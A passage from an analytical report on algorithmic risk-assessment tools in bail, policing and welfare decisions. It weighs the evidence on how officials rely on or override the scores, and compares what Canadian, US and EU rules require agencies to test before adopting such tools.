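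These figures measure how often decision-makers agree with a score, but not how much the score influences them. Officers' 95 per cent agreement with VioGén could reflect very little influence or a great deal. If officers working alone would have chosen VioGén's level in 94 per cent of cases, the system changes almost none of their choices. If they would have chosen it in 70 per cent, which is how often the Dane County commissioner agreed with the PSA without seeing it, they adopt VioGén's level in 25 of every 30 cases where they would otherwise have chosen a different one.

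The rules and the questionnaires also make recorded agreement harder to interpret. VioGén lets officers raise a risk level but not lower it, so an officer who thinks a level is too high cannot record the disagreement. Staff also supply many of the answers both tools use to calculate risk. Someone who knows the questions well can influence the result through their answers, and the records will then show that they agreed with it.

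Either agency could have measured the missing baseline before launch by using the third arm of the practitioner test, in which staff decide past cases before seeing the tool's output. For VioGén, the test would also need some cases in which the correct risk level was lower than the officer would instinctively choose, because the system does not let officers lower a risk level that is too high.

### Mecklenburg County's other reforms

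Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, switched to the PSA from another risk tool in 2014 and changed its pretrial policies at the same time. *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, by the US social policy research organisation MDRC, reports that courts afterwards used financial bail less and detained a smaller share of defendants. Convictions and guilty pleas fell, perhaps because people who were already home had less reason to plead guilty. Missed court dates and new charges did not increase, even though a larger share of defendants faced felony charges.

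Most of the change in release conditions happened at a step in the process before staff had completed the PSA report, so MDRC concludes that the information in it could have had at most a small effect on the conditions judges set. Another county that adopted the PSA because of these results, without the accompanying reforms, might see no change.

This is one of the easiest problems to foresee. Following a few dozen cases from arrest to release would have shown that officials decided many of them before a score existed. The county could then have moved the score to an earlier step or spent the money on the earlier decision instead.

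### Lucas County's results, twice

Lucas County, Ohio, began using the PSA in January 2015. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that developed the tool, soon reported in *New Data From Ohio Validates PSA Impact* that the share of defendants whom the court released without bail had risen from 14 to almost 28 per cent. A press release from the foundation added that missed court dates had fallen from 41 to 29 per cent of released defendants, and arrests for violent crimes from 5 to 3 per cent. The first page now carries a notice that the research behind these conclusions "could not be reproduced".

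Arnold Ventures paid for a second analysis with more years of data, *Replication and Extension of the Lucas County PSA Project*, by Lowenkamp, DeMichele and Warren. It compared 23,447 jail bookings from 2012 to 2014 with 24,900 from 2015 to 2018. Missed court dates fell from 30 to 24 per cent, half the drop originally announced. New arrests fell from 20 to 15 per cent and new violent arrests from 6 to 4 per cent. The share of people released before trial by any means also fell, from 86 to 80 per cent, though the summary elsewhere reports no decrease.

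The fall in releases may be due to a change in who was booked into jail, so it does not prove that the PSA made judges harsher. The county was booking about 1,600 fewer people a year, and the share of bookings with a felony charge rose from 31 to 40 per cent. The people who were easiest to release may no longer have been arriving at the jail.

The drop in bookings also affects the estimate for missed court dates. Lowenkamp and colleagues estimate that there were nearly 3,350 fewer missed court dates after the PSA was introduced. That figure appears to include people who were never booked into the jail. Applying the old rates to the bookings that did not happen, as well as to those that did, gives a reduction of about 3,300. Staff calculate the PSA after booking, so it cannot have prevented those bookings. Among people actually booked in each period, the number of missed court dates fell by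 about 1,300, and other reforms may explain part of that decline.

A federal court order may also explain why release without bail doubled. To relieve crowding, the order had long required the jail to release people with certain charges. In the original research, releases under the order fell from 38.4 to 4.3 per cent after the PSA was introduced. These figures come from the work that nobody could reproduce, but if they are right, judges may have been releasing many people whom the court order would previously have freed.

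Later research has not separated these causes. Butcher, Cissner and Jensen (2026), in *The Impact of Jail Reduction Strategies on Community Safety*, studied Lucas County and New Orleans, which introduced the PSA alongside diversion programmes, reviews of who was in jail and other measures. They found fewer bookings and less reoffending in both places, and they credit the strategies as a whole, including decisions informed by a risk score. But their baseline year for Lucas County is 2015, when judges there already had the PSA, so the changes they measured between 2015 and 2022 do not include its introduction.

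Random assignment, as used in Dane County, would have separated the PSA's effect from the effects of the other reforms made at the same time. Giving the county's data to a second team before anyone announced a result would have been a smaller precaution, and it would have caught the figures that could not be reproduced. About 30 places were using the PSA or preparing to when the foundation presented Lucas County as evidence that it worked.

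### What two reviews found

Reviews that pool such studies have the same weaknesses. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise two such reviews. Viljoen and colleagues (2019) combined 22 observational studies and found that risk tools were associated with less incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and less reoffending (0.85). An odds ratio compares the odds of an event with and without the tool, and 1 means no difference. If half of defendants were jailed without a tool, a ratio of 0.63 would mean that about 39 per cent were jailed with one. If 30 per cent reoffended without a tool, a ratio of 0.85 would mean that about 27 per cent did with one.

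A fall from 50 to 39 per cent would be a major success for most counties, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small. The quality of the evidence is a better reason for caution, since more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall evidence as weak. The pooled figure is much more favourable than the results from Virginia, where Stevenson and Doleac found almost no change in diversion.

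Lawson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 21 articles on race and ethnicity and found little evidence that tools affected groups differently, but also few high-quality studies. A shortage of good studies would produce the same finding even if many tools widened racial gaps, so an agency should not take the review as showing that its own tool won't widen them.

### Heavy reliance and frequent override

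Laboratory studies suggest that people may follow an algorithm's bad advice, as the food benefits caseworkers did on easy questions. Where risk scores are already in use, how often decision-makers disagree with them varies greatly.

| Officials and tool | Recommendations or scores they departed from |
|---|---|
| Kentucky judges, advice not to require money | about 54% |
| Allegheny hotline staff, "mandatory" label | 34% |
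| Dane County commissioner, PSA | 24% |
| Spanish police, VioGén | 5% |
| Catalan prison staff, RisCanvi | 3% |

The effort required to override a recommendation does not explain the differences. Allegheny staff needed a supervisor's approval to override a label and still rejected a third of them, whereas Kentucky judges needed only a few words to override theirs.

Whether people defer to an algorithm may depend on the kind of task. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, such as a pilot checking for a fault, where a correct answer exists and a person could in principle find it. Distrust of algorithms appears more often when people forecast what someone will do. The American judges fit this pattern, but VioGén and RisCanvi also make forecasts, and their users seldom disagree with them.

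Fear of blame is an explanation that fits more of the cases. In Albright's model, a judge who releases someone risks a visible mistake, while nobody can prove that a detained person would have behaved well if released. Judges therefore have reason to override lenient advice and accept harsh advice, especially before an election. A police officer who keeps the risk level VioGén assigned can point to it if the victim is later harmed. Laboratory experiments leave out blame, so they could not have predicted these patterns. Nobody has tested the explanation across countries, and the Spanish officers may agree with the scores partly because they help produce them.

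Field evidence on race supports the laboratory findings. Green and Chen's participants responded more strongly to high scores for Black defendants, and Kentucky judges departed more often from lenient recommendations for Black defendants. In both settings, people with the same score were treated differently depending on their race. Field studies also support the finding that an algorithm can change what people do without improving their forecasts, since Kentucky's recommendation influenced judges who already knew the risk level.

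Experience seems to have weakened the tools' influence on judges in Kentucky and Virginia. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take the decline in Virginia as a reason to worry less about automation bias. But a judge might reject most recommendations to release and accept nearly every recommendation to detain, and a single override rate would hide that difference. A pre-adoption test should therefore count overrides of lenient and harsh advice separately.

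## What current laws and directives require agencies to test

Green wrote in 2022 that no policy required an agency to test people and an algorithm together before deploying the algorithm. Governments have since rewritten the main rules, but as of December 2026 neither the US government's instructions to its own agencies nor the EU's AI Act requires such a test. Canada's directive on automated decisions, as amended in 2023, did not require one either, and a published draft of the 2025 amendments would not have added the requirement.

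Most of these rules require agencies to provide or describe human oversight, but not to show that it works. An agency can describe oversight by writing that a trained caseworker reviews every score and may override it. To show that the oversight works, the agency would need evidence from decisions, such as how often caseworkers rejected wrong scores and whether they made fewer mistakes with the tool than without it.

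### Canada's directive and its scored questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in April 2019, and departments had to comply from April 2020. It applies to federal departments, not to provincial courts or local police. It covers any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", so a department cannot avoid it by leaving the final decision to an officer. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive covers systems that only support a decision.

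A department has to complete an impact assessment before launch. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire that staff should fill in at the start of the design phase and again just before launch, when they publish the results. Its 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points, and its 41 safeguard questions are worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the safeguard points deducts 15 per cent from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level and the duties at that level. The duties below come from the 2023 version of the directive.

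| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Outside review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Final decision | Machine may decide | Machine may decide | Person | Person |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

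Suppose a benefits tool scores 95 risk points, or 56 per cent, which puts it at Level III. If the department earns 62 of the 77 safeguard points, the score falls to about 81 points, or 48 per cent, which puts the tool at Level II. Under the 2023 duties, the department would no longer need the deputy head's approval or a person to make the final decision. Good answers about data quality, privacy and consultation can therefore remove the requirement for a human decision-maker, although they provide no evidence of how well the tool decides on its own.

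A department that has never studied a possible harm could also end up at a lower level than one that studied it and found a problem. Under the scoring instructions, staff who do not know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score, which on a risk question indicates the least risk.

The 2023 text requires departments to test only the tool before launch. They must develop processes to test the data and the underlying model for "unintended biases" and other factors that could make outcomes unfair. At Level IV they also need "a means to verify that training has been completed", but this does not measure skill. The directive requires departments to publish information on how effectively a system meets its programme's objectives. That could include the quality of officers' decisions, but departments do not have to publish this information before launch.

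Outside experts might notice the gap. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, review is compulsory from Level II upwards. Under the 2023 text, a department could instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The experts advise but cannot block a launch. The Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, can refuse a Level IV system. This is a stronger check than most other governments have, but no rule requires the Board to refuse a system whose effect on decisions is unknown.

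Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025 to "enhance testing and monitoring" and strengthen the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The detailed proposals appear in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft from the previous November. It would have added three duties that bear on how people use a system:

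- Test the data and model for accuracy as well as bias before launch.
- Record "human overrides" once the system is running, and use them to find and correct problems.
- Send the Treasury Board Secretariat, before launch, a summary of how the use of the system is "fair, effective, transparent" and compliant.

The summary comes closest to requiring officials to show that a system works, because they would have to argue that its use is effective. But the draft did not specify what evidence they would need, so a department could rely on the model's accuracy. Override records would be useful, but they begin after launch and do not show which overrides were right. At Levels III and IV, the draft would also have required people to review the system's output "for accuracy and appropriateness", but it would not have required the department to check how well they did it.

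Canada's rules allow better tests. The directive excludes systems in test environments, which the draft defined as those with no effect on real clients. A department could therefore run an experiment with officers on old files, or a silent run, before the directive's duties apply. A live pilot would count as production under the draft's definition, so the department would have to finish the assessment first.

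### US federal agencies

Vought (2025) set out the current instructions for US federal agencies in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, usually known as M-25-21. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president. M-25-21 applies to the executive branch, so it does not govern federal judges or the county courts that use the PSA.

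The strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including risk assessments of individuals in law enforcement and decisions about bail, parole, sentencing and eligibility for benefits.

An agency can rebut that presumption by arguing that its officials do not rely on the score enough for it to be a principal basis. Human oversight alone is not enough to rebut it, because AI can be high-impact with or without oversight. But to know how much a score affects decisions, an agency has to compare decisions made with and without it, as the Dane County trial did. Vought did not require that comparison. An agency that claims an exception has to record its reasoning and publish a summary, so outsiders can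 at least see the claim.

For high-impact uses, agencies must "develop pre-deployment testing" that reflects "expected real-world outcomes". An agency could include officials in the test, but it can comply by testing the software alone. If the agency cannot inspect the source code, model or data, the memorandum suggests "querying the AI service and observing the outputs". Querying would measure how often a score is wrong, but not how a parole officer uses it.

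Agencies must complete the impact assessment before deployment. It covers the data, costs, effects on civil rights and plans for reassessment. It must also state the expected benefit "as compared to existing agency processes", which is close to the comparison Green wants. But agencies may support the claim with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis", so a written argument that staff will decide faster or more consistently is enough. The clause would amount to a pre-adoption test if the memorandum required metrics that measure officials' decisions.

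M-25-21 also requires agencies to ensure "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight for operators" so that they can interpret the output and act on it. An agency could reasonably read "assessment" as a test that shows practitioners some deliberately wrong scores among correct ones, but it could also give staff a short quiz about the software. The memorandum sets no pass mark for either. M-24-10, the 2024 memorandum it replaced, told agencies to combat automation bias among operators, but M-25-21 does not mention automation bias.

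Watching people use the system is only recommended. An appendix on public feedback lists "direct usability testing, such as observing users interacting with the system" alongside public hearings and comment forms, and an agency may choose any of these.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document their compliance, and must stop any high-impact use that does not comply. There are two ways around the duties:

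- **Waivers.** An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer has to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency has to publish a summary.
- **Pilots.** A pilot of limited scale and duration is exempt if the chief AI officer certifies it. People should be able to opt in and out where possible, and the agency should still follow the minimum practices where practicable.

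The pilot exemption makes it easier to run a field trial before committing to a tool. It also allows a pilot with no comparison group, from which the agency could not tell whether decisions improved.

Someone inside the agency can refuse approval. A reviewer from the same agency who did not help develop the system comments on the assessment, and an official then signs to accept the risk. That official may be the person who wants the tool, because the memorandum encourages agencies to give this role to whoever is accountable for the results. It also states that it creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by the tool could not use the memorandum to challenge an agency that had skipped a test.

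### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides duties between a system's provider, usually the company that develops it, and its deployer, such as the agency that uses it. Its list of high-risk uses includes tools that help public authorities decide who is eligible for benefits and tools that help police assess the risk of reoffending. As adopted in 2024, the Act always treats a listed system that profiles people as high-risk, so an agency could not avoid that classification by arguing that staff give a risk score little weight.

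These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. For systems that public authorities already use, the 2024 text set a compliance deadline of August 2030.

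Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, shows the Act as amended in July. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. The accuracy duty therefore concerns the system's output.

Article 14 covers human oversight and, unusually among these laws, names automation bias. Providers must supply a system in a way that enables its overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it. The overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output.

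People who can reject a score may still fail to reject it when it is wrong. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment could ignore a recommender that they knew might discriminate, but its bias still affected their choices. A provider could cite a warning on the screen, a training manual and an override button as evidence that overseers "are enabled". Article 14 does not require a study of whether these measures help people catch more errors.

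The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. An agency may act on a match only after two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national lawmakers can exempt police and border control if they consider the requirement disproportionate. A second reviewer adds little if both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, and the Act does not require anyone to check whether they do.

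The Act's other testing duties might fill the gap. Under the 2024 text, providers must test high-risk systems against predefined metrics before putting them on the market, and must consider the knowledge and training that users are likely to have. A cautious provider could conclude that it must test with users. Whether it must may depend on technical standards, because a provider that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared. The rest, which are to cover topics including human oversight, were still in development.

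For most of the uses on the list, the provider checks its own compliance, and no outside body approves the system before sale. Regulators can later order a provider to correct or withdraw a system that breaks the rules.

The agency's own duties are in Articles 26 and 27. As adopted in 2024, Article 26 requires it to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 27 requires public bodies and some private ones to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system. The assessment has to cover:

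- the processes in which the agency will use the system, and how long and how often it will do so
- the groups of people it is likely to affect, and the specific harms they might suffer
- "a description of the implementation of human oversight measures"
- what the agency will do if those harms occur, including how people can complain.

The item on oversight explicitly requires a description, which an agency can provide by explaining who will review the scores and under which instructions. In similar cases, the agency may also rely on an earlier assessment or one by the provider. That saves work, but a good result with one agency's staff may not hold for another's, as the differences between Kentucky, Virginia and Allegheny County suggest.

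An agency then has to notify the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, of the results, but it does not need the authority's permission to go ahead. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, confirms that the duty starts on 2 December 2027. The draft template follows Article 27 item by item and is open for comment until 15 January 2027. The Commission could still add a question about what evidence an agency has that its overseers catch errors. An agency could answer "none" and comply, because the Act does not require agencies to test this and a template cannot add that duty. The regulator would at least learn which agencies had checked whether their overseers catch errors.

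Until December 2027, agencies in the EU mainly have to follow data protection law, which limits decisions made solely by machine. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* describes guidance from July 2025 on when a human reviewer's involvement is more than a formality. Among other things, reviewers have to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm leaves out. An agency can measure this in a test with staff, but the guidance explains an existing law and does not create a new duty to test before adoption.

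### EU limits on field trials

The AI Act also makes some field trials harder to run before adoption. Article 60 lets providers, often with an agency as partner, test listed high-risk systems in real conditions before putting them on the market. But according to Osborne Clarke's text, test subjects must normally give informed consent and may withdraw at any time without giving a reason.

For a bail trial like Dane County's, the subjects would presumably include defendants, and asking for their consent could distort the results, as explained earlier. In law enforcement, researchers can skip consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but then neither the test nor its outcome may have "any negative effect on the subjects". A silent run would meet that condition, but a trial would not if officers treated some suspects more strictly because they saw a high score.

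The 2024 text also limits these tests to six months, with one possible six-month extension. In a court as busy as Dane County's, a year of hearings would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of about 10 points in the error rate, but a much smaller chance of detecting one of 5 points.

Article 60 applies only before a system goes on the market or into service. An agency could still buy a system that complies with the Act, assign it at random to half of its staff, and decide later whether to extend it. It could also test how staff use the system on closed cases, which would not affect anyone. Neither approach is compulsory, and an agency that wants to learn before it commits would need a contract it can end.

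### US bills that assess the whole process

The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require assessments to cover the whole decision process. Congress did not pass the versions introduced in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and the sponsors introduced another in 2025. Since 2022, the bill has used the term "augmented critical decision process" for any process that uses an automated system to make an important decision about someone's job, housing, credit, health care or similar services. A lender's process, for example, would include the credit score, the screen that displays it, the loan officer and the lender's rules for overriding the score.

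A company would have to assess such a process before and after deploying it. If the new process replaced an existing one, the company would also have to evaluate the old process, including its known failures, and say what the new one should improve. The company would then test how well the automated system or the whole process performs, and look for differences between groups.

A company that took the second option seriously would compare loan officers' decisions under the old process with their decisions under the new one, which would produce the evidence that is missing elsewhere. However, the word "or" lets a company test only the software, and the bill also accepts an explanation of why the company did no testing under test conditions. Rules that require an assessment of the whole process therefore also need to require measurement of the decisions it produces.

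The bill would cover large companies under the authority of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and some of their suppliers, so it would not apply to courts or welfare offices. Companies would send summaries to the FTC, which would publish selected details. The FTC could act against companies that broke the rules, but companies would not need FTC approval to launch an algorithm.

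### California, Colorado and Australia

California's SB 36, a 2019 act, requires every pretrial services agency that uses a risk-scoring tool to validate the tool itself. Agencies had to do this by 1 July 2021 and must repeat it at least every three years. Each validation must measure how accurately the tool predicts missed court dates and new offences, and whether it is biased by gender, race or ethnicity. Agencies must publish the results.

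These duties are more exact than anything in M-25-21 or Article 27 because the law specifies which predictions and groups to examine. A rule like this might have exposed Pennington County's weak failure-to-appear score years earlier. But an agency can adopt a tool before validating it, and no one has to approve the result. California's Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state's courts, also has to publish data on outcomes and possible bias in pretrial release. Without a comparison group, those data cannot show how much a tool changed outcomes in the counties that use one.

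The AI law that Colorado's governor signed in 2024 covers systems that are a "substantial factor" in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and essential government services, among others. An organisation using such a system would have to assess the risk of discrimination every year and after any major change. The assessment would list the metrics used to evaluate the system and describe the safeguards for users, including oversight, but it would not have to include results on how people make decisions with the system. The legislature later postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026 and has repeatedly reconsidered its duties, so the current requirements may differ from the 2024 text.

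Australia's work on automated decisions grew out of Robodebt, a scheme in which the government used averaged income figures to claim debts from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. In 2023 a royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Under it, agencies would explain in plain language when they use automation, publish the rules and algorithms so that experts can examine them, and give people a clear way to seek review. The commission also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on a framework in November 2024. These measures would make a faulty formula easier to find, but they do not include a test of how officials respond to a score, perhaps because Robodebt's main failure was removing human checks.

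### Comparing the rules

The table covers only what each text requires. Canada's row is based on the 2023 directive, the EU's on duties that start in December 2027, and Colorado's on the 2024 law.

| Instrument | Accuracy | Group fairness | Evidence on human use | Publication | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Check that data are accurate; the 2024 draft adds a test of the model | Test data and model for bias | None; training only | Full assessment results, before launch | Deputy head at Level III, Treasury Board at Level IV |
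| US memorandum M-25-21 | Test before deployment; method left open | Assess effects on civil rights | None specified; operators need "assessment" | List of AI uses, and summaries of waivers and exceptions | An official inside the agency |
| EU AI Act | Provider tests the system and declares its accuracy | Provider checks data for bias; agency lists risks to groups | None specified; agency describes oversight | Summary in an EU database, with exceptions for police | No approval of the agency's assessment; regulators can act later |
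| US Algorithmic Accountability bill | Test the system or the process, or explain why not | Evaluate differences between groups | Possible, if the company tests the process | Selected details, through the FTC | None before launch |
| California's pretrial law | Validate at least every three years | Measure bias by gender, race and ethnicity | None | Validation results | None |
| Colorado's AI law | List the metrics used | Assess the risk of discrimination | None; describe oversight | Public summary of the systems in use | None before launch |

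The earlier example of the invented judge illustrates these differences. Suppose the judge makes 300 errors alone and the tool makes 250, but the judge makes 330 with the tool because the judge yields to it mostly when it is wrong. Suppose also that the tool's errors do not differ between groups, and that the agency trains the judge and writes a clear policy on overrides.

This tool would pass a California validation. A Canadian department could test the model, publish its answers and get approval without discovering the problem. A US federal agency could cite the fall from 300 errors to 250 as the tool's expected benefit, and an official could sign off in good faith. In the EU, the provider would declare the tool's accuracy, and the agency would describe a judge who has the authority to disregard the tool. A company covered by the Algorithmic Accountability bill would find the 330 errors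 only if it chose to test the process as well as the system.

The same rules could count against a tool that helps, such as the weaker invented tool, which is less accurate than the judge but still reduces the judge's errors. To justify adopting it, an agency would need evidence about the judge's decisions that none of these rules requires it to collect.

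## The dispute over mandatory impact assessments

Few people object to agencies studying an algorithm before they use it. The dispute is about whether the law should require these studies, and who may block the algorithm if the results are bad. The term "impact assessment" settles neither point. Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, call it an umbrella term that leaves many questions open.

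### The case for assessing before buying

Reisman and colleagues set out the best-known proposal for public agencies, which the AI Now Institute, a US research institute, published in 2018. They want the assessment to happen before an agency commits itself, because the public and elected officials can still push back at that point. An agency would take these steps:

1. Disclose the system, its purpose, the planned rules for using it and the timetable.
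2. Evaluate possible errors, bias and harm, and explain how it would deal with them.
3. Plan how outside researchers will examine the system once it is running, for example within six months.
4. Invite public comments.
5. Answer challenges from people who think the assessment is inadequate, before an oversight body or in court.

The agency would repeat the process regularly, perhaps every two years.

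The duty would apply no matter how the agency acquired the system. The data company Palantir gave its software to the New Orleans police for free, which made the arrangement less visible to the city council. After journalists revealed it, the mayor's office let the contract expire. A rule that covered only purchases would also exclude the PSA, which is free.

Reisman and colleagues define a system as more than its software. They write that to evaluate a risk score, an agency has to understand how judges and police officers "influence its inputs and interpret its outputs". They nearly call for a test of the whole decision process, but they leave the method to the agency, which could describe how judges ought to use the score without observing any judge. Outside researchers would normally begin their review only after launch, although they could use the comment period to ask for an earlier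 one.

In 2026 the argument moved to whether states should use AI at all, when the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making*, by Nicole Ozer and Brady Hirsch, criticised state leaders for planning how to use AI before making that decision. It cites a survey in which, by 2024, 59 per cent of state and local government employees reported that their agency had made an AI application available. Ozer and Hirsch offer states several ways to organise the decision about whether to use AI.

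An agency can sensibly decide whether to adopt an algorithm before studying how officials would use it when the objection is one of principle. But when the objection depends on whether officials would decide better with the tool, as it does for a risk score, the agency needs some evidence of how they use it before making a final decision.

### What assessments can change inside an organisation

Some researchers support impact assessments but expect less from them. Selbst argues that companies will always have some discretion in an assessment, because they know more than regulators do. The profit motive and the wish to avoid liability discourage companies from considering harms early. A developer that writes down a likely harm, for instance, may create evidence for a future lawsuit.

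Selbst is more hopeful about documentation, which can inform later policy even when companies comply imperfectly. He also suggests that regulators learn where the "pause points" in software development are, so that they can ask for information when companies are able to provide it. For a risk score, one such point might come after the developer has fitted the model but before it has decided how to display the score. A laboratory test of several displays would then be cheap, and the developer could still act on the result.

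Another concern is who decides what to measure. *Assembling Accountability*, from the US research institute Data & Society, distinguishes impacts from harms. In hiring, an impact might be a difference between an algorithm's error rates for men and women, while the harm is that someone unfairly loses out on a job. Someone has to choose which measurement represents the harm, and Metcalf and colleagues (2021) argue that unequal power shapes what counts as an adequate assessment. They want the measured impact to match the harm as closely as possible.

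A county could report that its risk scores predict equally well for Black and white defendants and call this an acceptable impact. If judges then responded more strongly to high scores for Black defendants, as Green and Chen's lay participants did, more Black defendants would go to jail while the reported impact stayed the same. An assessment that measured judges' decisions would come closer to measuring this harm.

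Data & Society also warns against "defaulting to self-assessment and narrow technical metrics". In *Assembling Accountability, from the Ground Up*, Moss, Singh and colleagues (2021) cite Canada as a country where developers assess their own systems. Supporters can answer, as Reisman and colleagues do, that an agency has to study its own systems to become competent at buying and running them. Reisman and colleagues add outside review and a right of challenge because they do not expect self-assessment to be enough.

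A case in San José, California, suggests how much an assessment can do without legal force. In July 2023 the city council told staff to evaluate software that recognises objects in images for enforcing parking limits. The city mounted cameras on a vehicle that drove through one district. The software learned to detect potholes and illegal dumping, but also tents and vehicles that people might be living in. City staff were already working with Data & Society on an assessment involving residents when *The Guardian* reported on the pilot on its front page.

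According to *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025), residents had raised many of the same concerns as the article, including that the city would punish homeless people instead of helping them, but the article got a stronger response. The city dropped its plans to detect tents and lived-in vehicles and turned to road safety, which residents had named as a priority during the assessment.

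Young and Kneese, whose institute ran the assessment, conclude that such processes rarely include anything that forces an organisation to act. This is one case, and the city might have changed its plans later without the press coverage. But the assessment seems to have influenced what the city did instead. City staff also thought that a more public assessment could have answered some of the concerns raised in the article in advance.

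### The cost of waiting

Opponents of a legal duty to do assessments can point out that an agency without a new tool still makes mistakes. If the estimate from the Colorado child protection trial is right, each month an agency spends assessing a similar tool before adopting it means that some children suffer injuries the tool could have prevented.

How much weight this deserves depends on the probability p that the tool helps, the t years that a test would delay adoption, and the m years the agency would need to notice and withdraw a harmful tool it had not tested. Suppose the invented judge, who makes 300 errors per 1,000 cases without the tool, will make either 260 or 330 with it. The agency decides 1,000 cases a year and would use the tool for five years.

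Testing first means giving up an average of 40 × t × p avoided errors. Adopting first means risking an average of 30 × m × (1 − p) extra errors. Adopting first is better when the former is larger, which happens when

p > 30m ÷ (40t + 30m).

| Time to withdraw a harmful tool | Adopt first if p is above (half-year test) | Adopt first if p is above (two-year test) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 60% | 27% |
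| 2 years | 75% | 43% |
| Never withdrawn (5 years) | 88% | 65% |

The calculation leaves out the price of the test and assumes that the test always gives the right answer. By this calculation, the objection is strong against long trials if the agency would notice harm quickly, but weak against a test lasting a few months when a harmful tool might run for years.

Agencies have little basis for assuming a high p. Of the three completed US trials described earlier, two found benefits and one found no significant change in outcomes. Agencies have even less basis for assuming a short m, because monitoring without a comparison group, as in Lucas County, Ohio, could miss harm for as long as the agency uses the tool.

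Small agencies have a stronger objection. The practitioner test specified earlier takes 612 hours of officials' time. At $60 an hour, that costs about $37,000, not counting what the agency pays experts to confirm the right answers. A state could easily afford this, but a county with one bail commissioner could not recruit the 204 judges the test needs, however much it paid. One remedy is to follow medical device rules, which make the manufacturer run the study. A developer or a state could test a risk score once for many counties. Each county would learn less about its own officials than from its own test, but most counties now have no such evidence.

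Opponents may also argue that an agency learns more by watching a tool in use than by testing it beforehand. Over months, officials change how they use a score, and some algorithms change too. An essay from the Social Science Research Council describes algorithms that adapt as people react to them and whose behaviour is hard to predict. For such algorithms, the results of a test before launch would soon be out of date. The PSA does not have this problem because its formula stays fixed between revisions, but judges' responses to it can still change over time.

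Supporters of mandatory assessments agree that agencies should monitor tools after launch, which is why Reisman and colleagues want agencies to renew their assessments. The dispute is over whether monitoring can replace a test before launch. To learn whether a tool helps, an agency needs to compare officials who have it with officials who do not, and that is easiest to arrange before everyone has it.

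Some people who see benefits in government use of AI also support stricter rules. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian US think tank, published Sill (2026), *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*. Sill expects AI to free public employees from routine work, but warns against letting it influence decisions about rights, benefits or safety without adequate testing and oversight. Sill recommends clear rules, human oversight and enforceable accountability.

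### The argument that testing protects tools that should be banned

In Dane County's trial, the commissioner could order cash bail whether or not he had a risk score, so the trial could not show what would happen if the county abolished cash bail. Even an excellent result would not have proved that the county needs a risk score. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges the broader criticism that much technical work on fairness "treats problematic features of the status quo as fixed".

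People who want to ban a tool have another reason to distrust tests. An algorithm can do harm even when it works as its designers intended, a problem Data & Society calls the "specification dilemma". A wrong facial recognition match can lead to a wrongful arrest, but accurate matches can also do harm, because people may stay away from a protest if police can identify everyone there. Better software and more careful officers would reduce wrongful arrests but not this deterrent to protest. A successful test might even make the deterrent more common by persuading more police forces to use the system.

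Green would answer this objection by ruling out some uses before any testing. A legislature could likewise ban some uses and require tests for the rest. Bans and assessments conflict mainly when officials offer an assessment in place of a ban. If a legislature would not pass a ban anyway, refusing to support an assessment law gives up a source of evidence and gains little.

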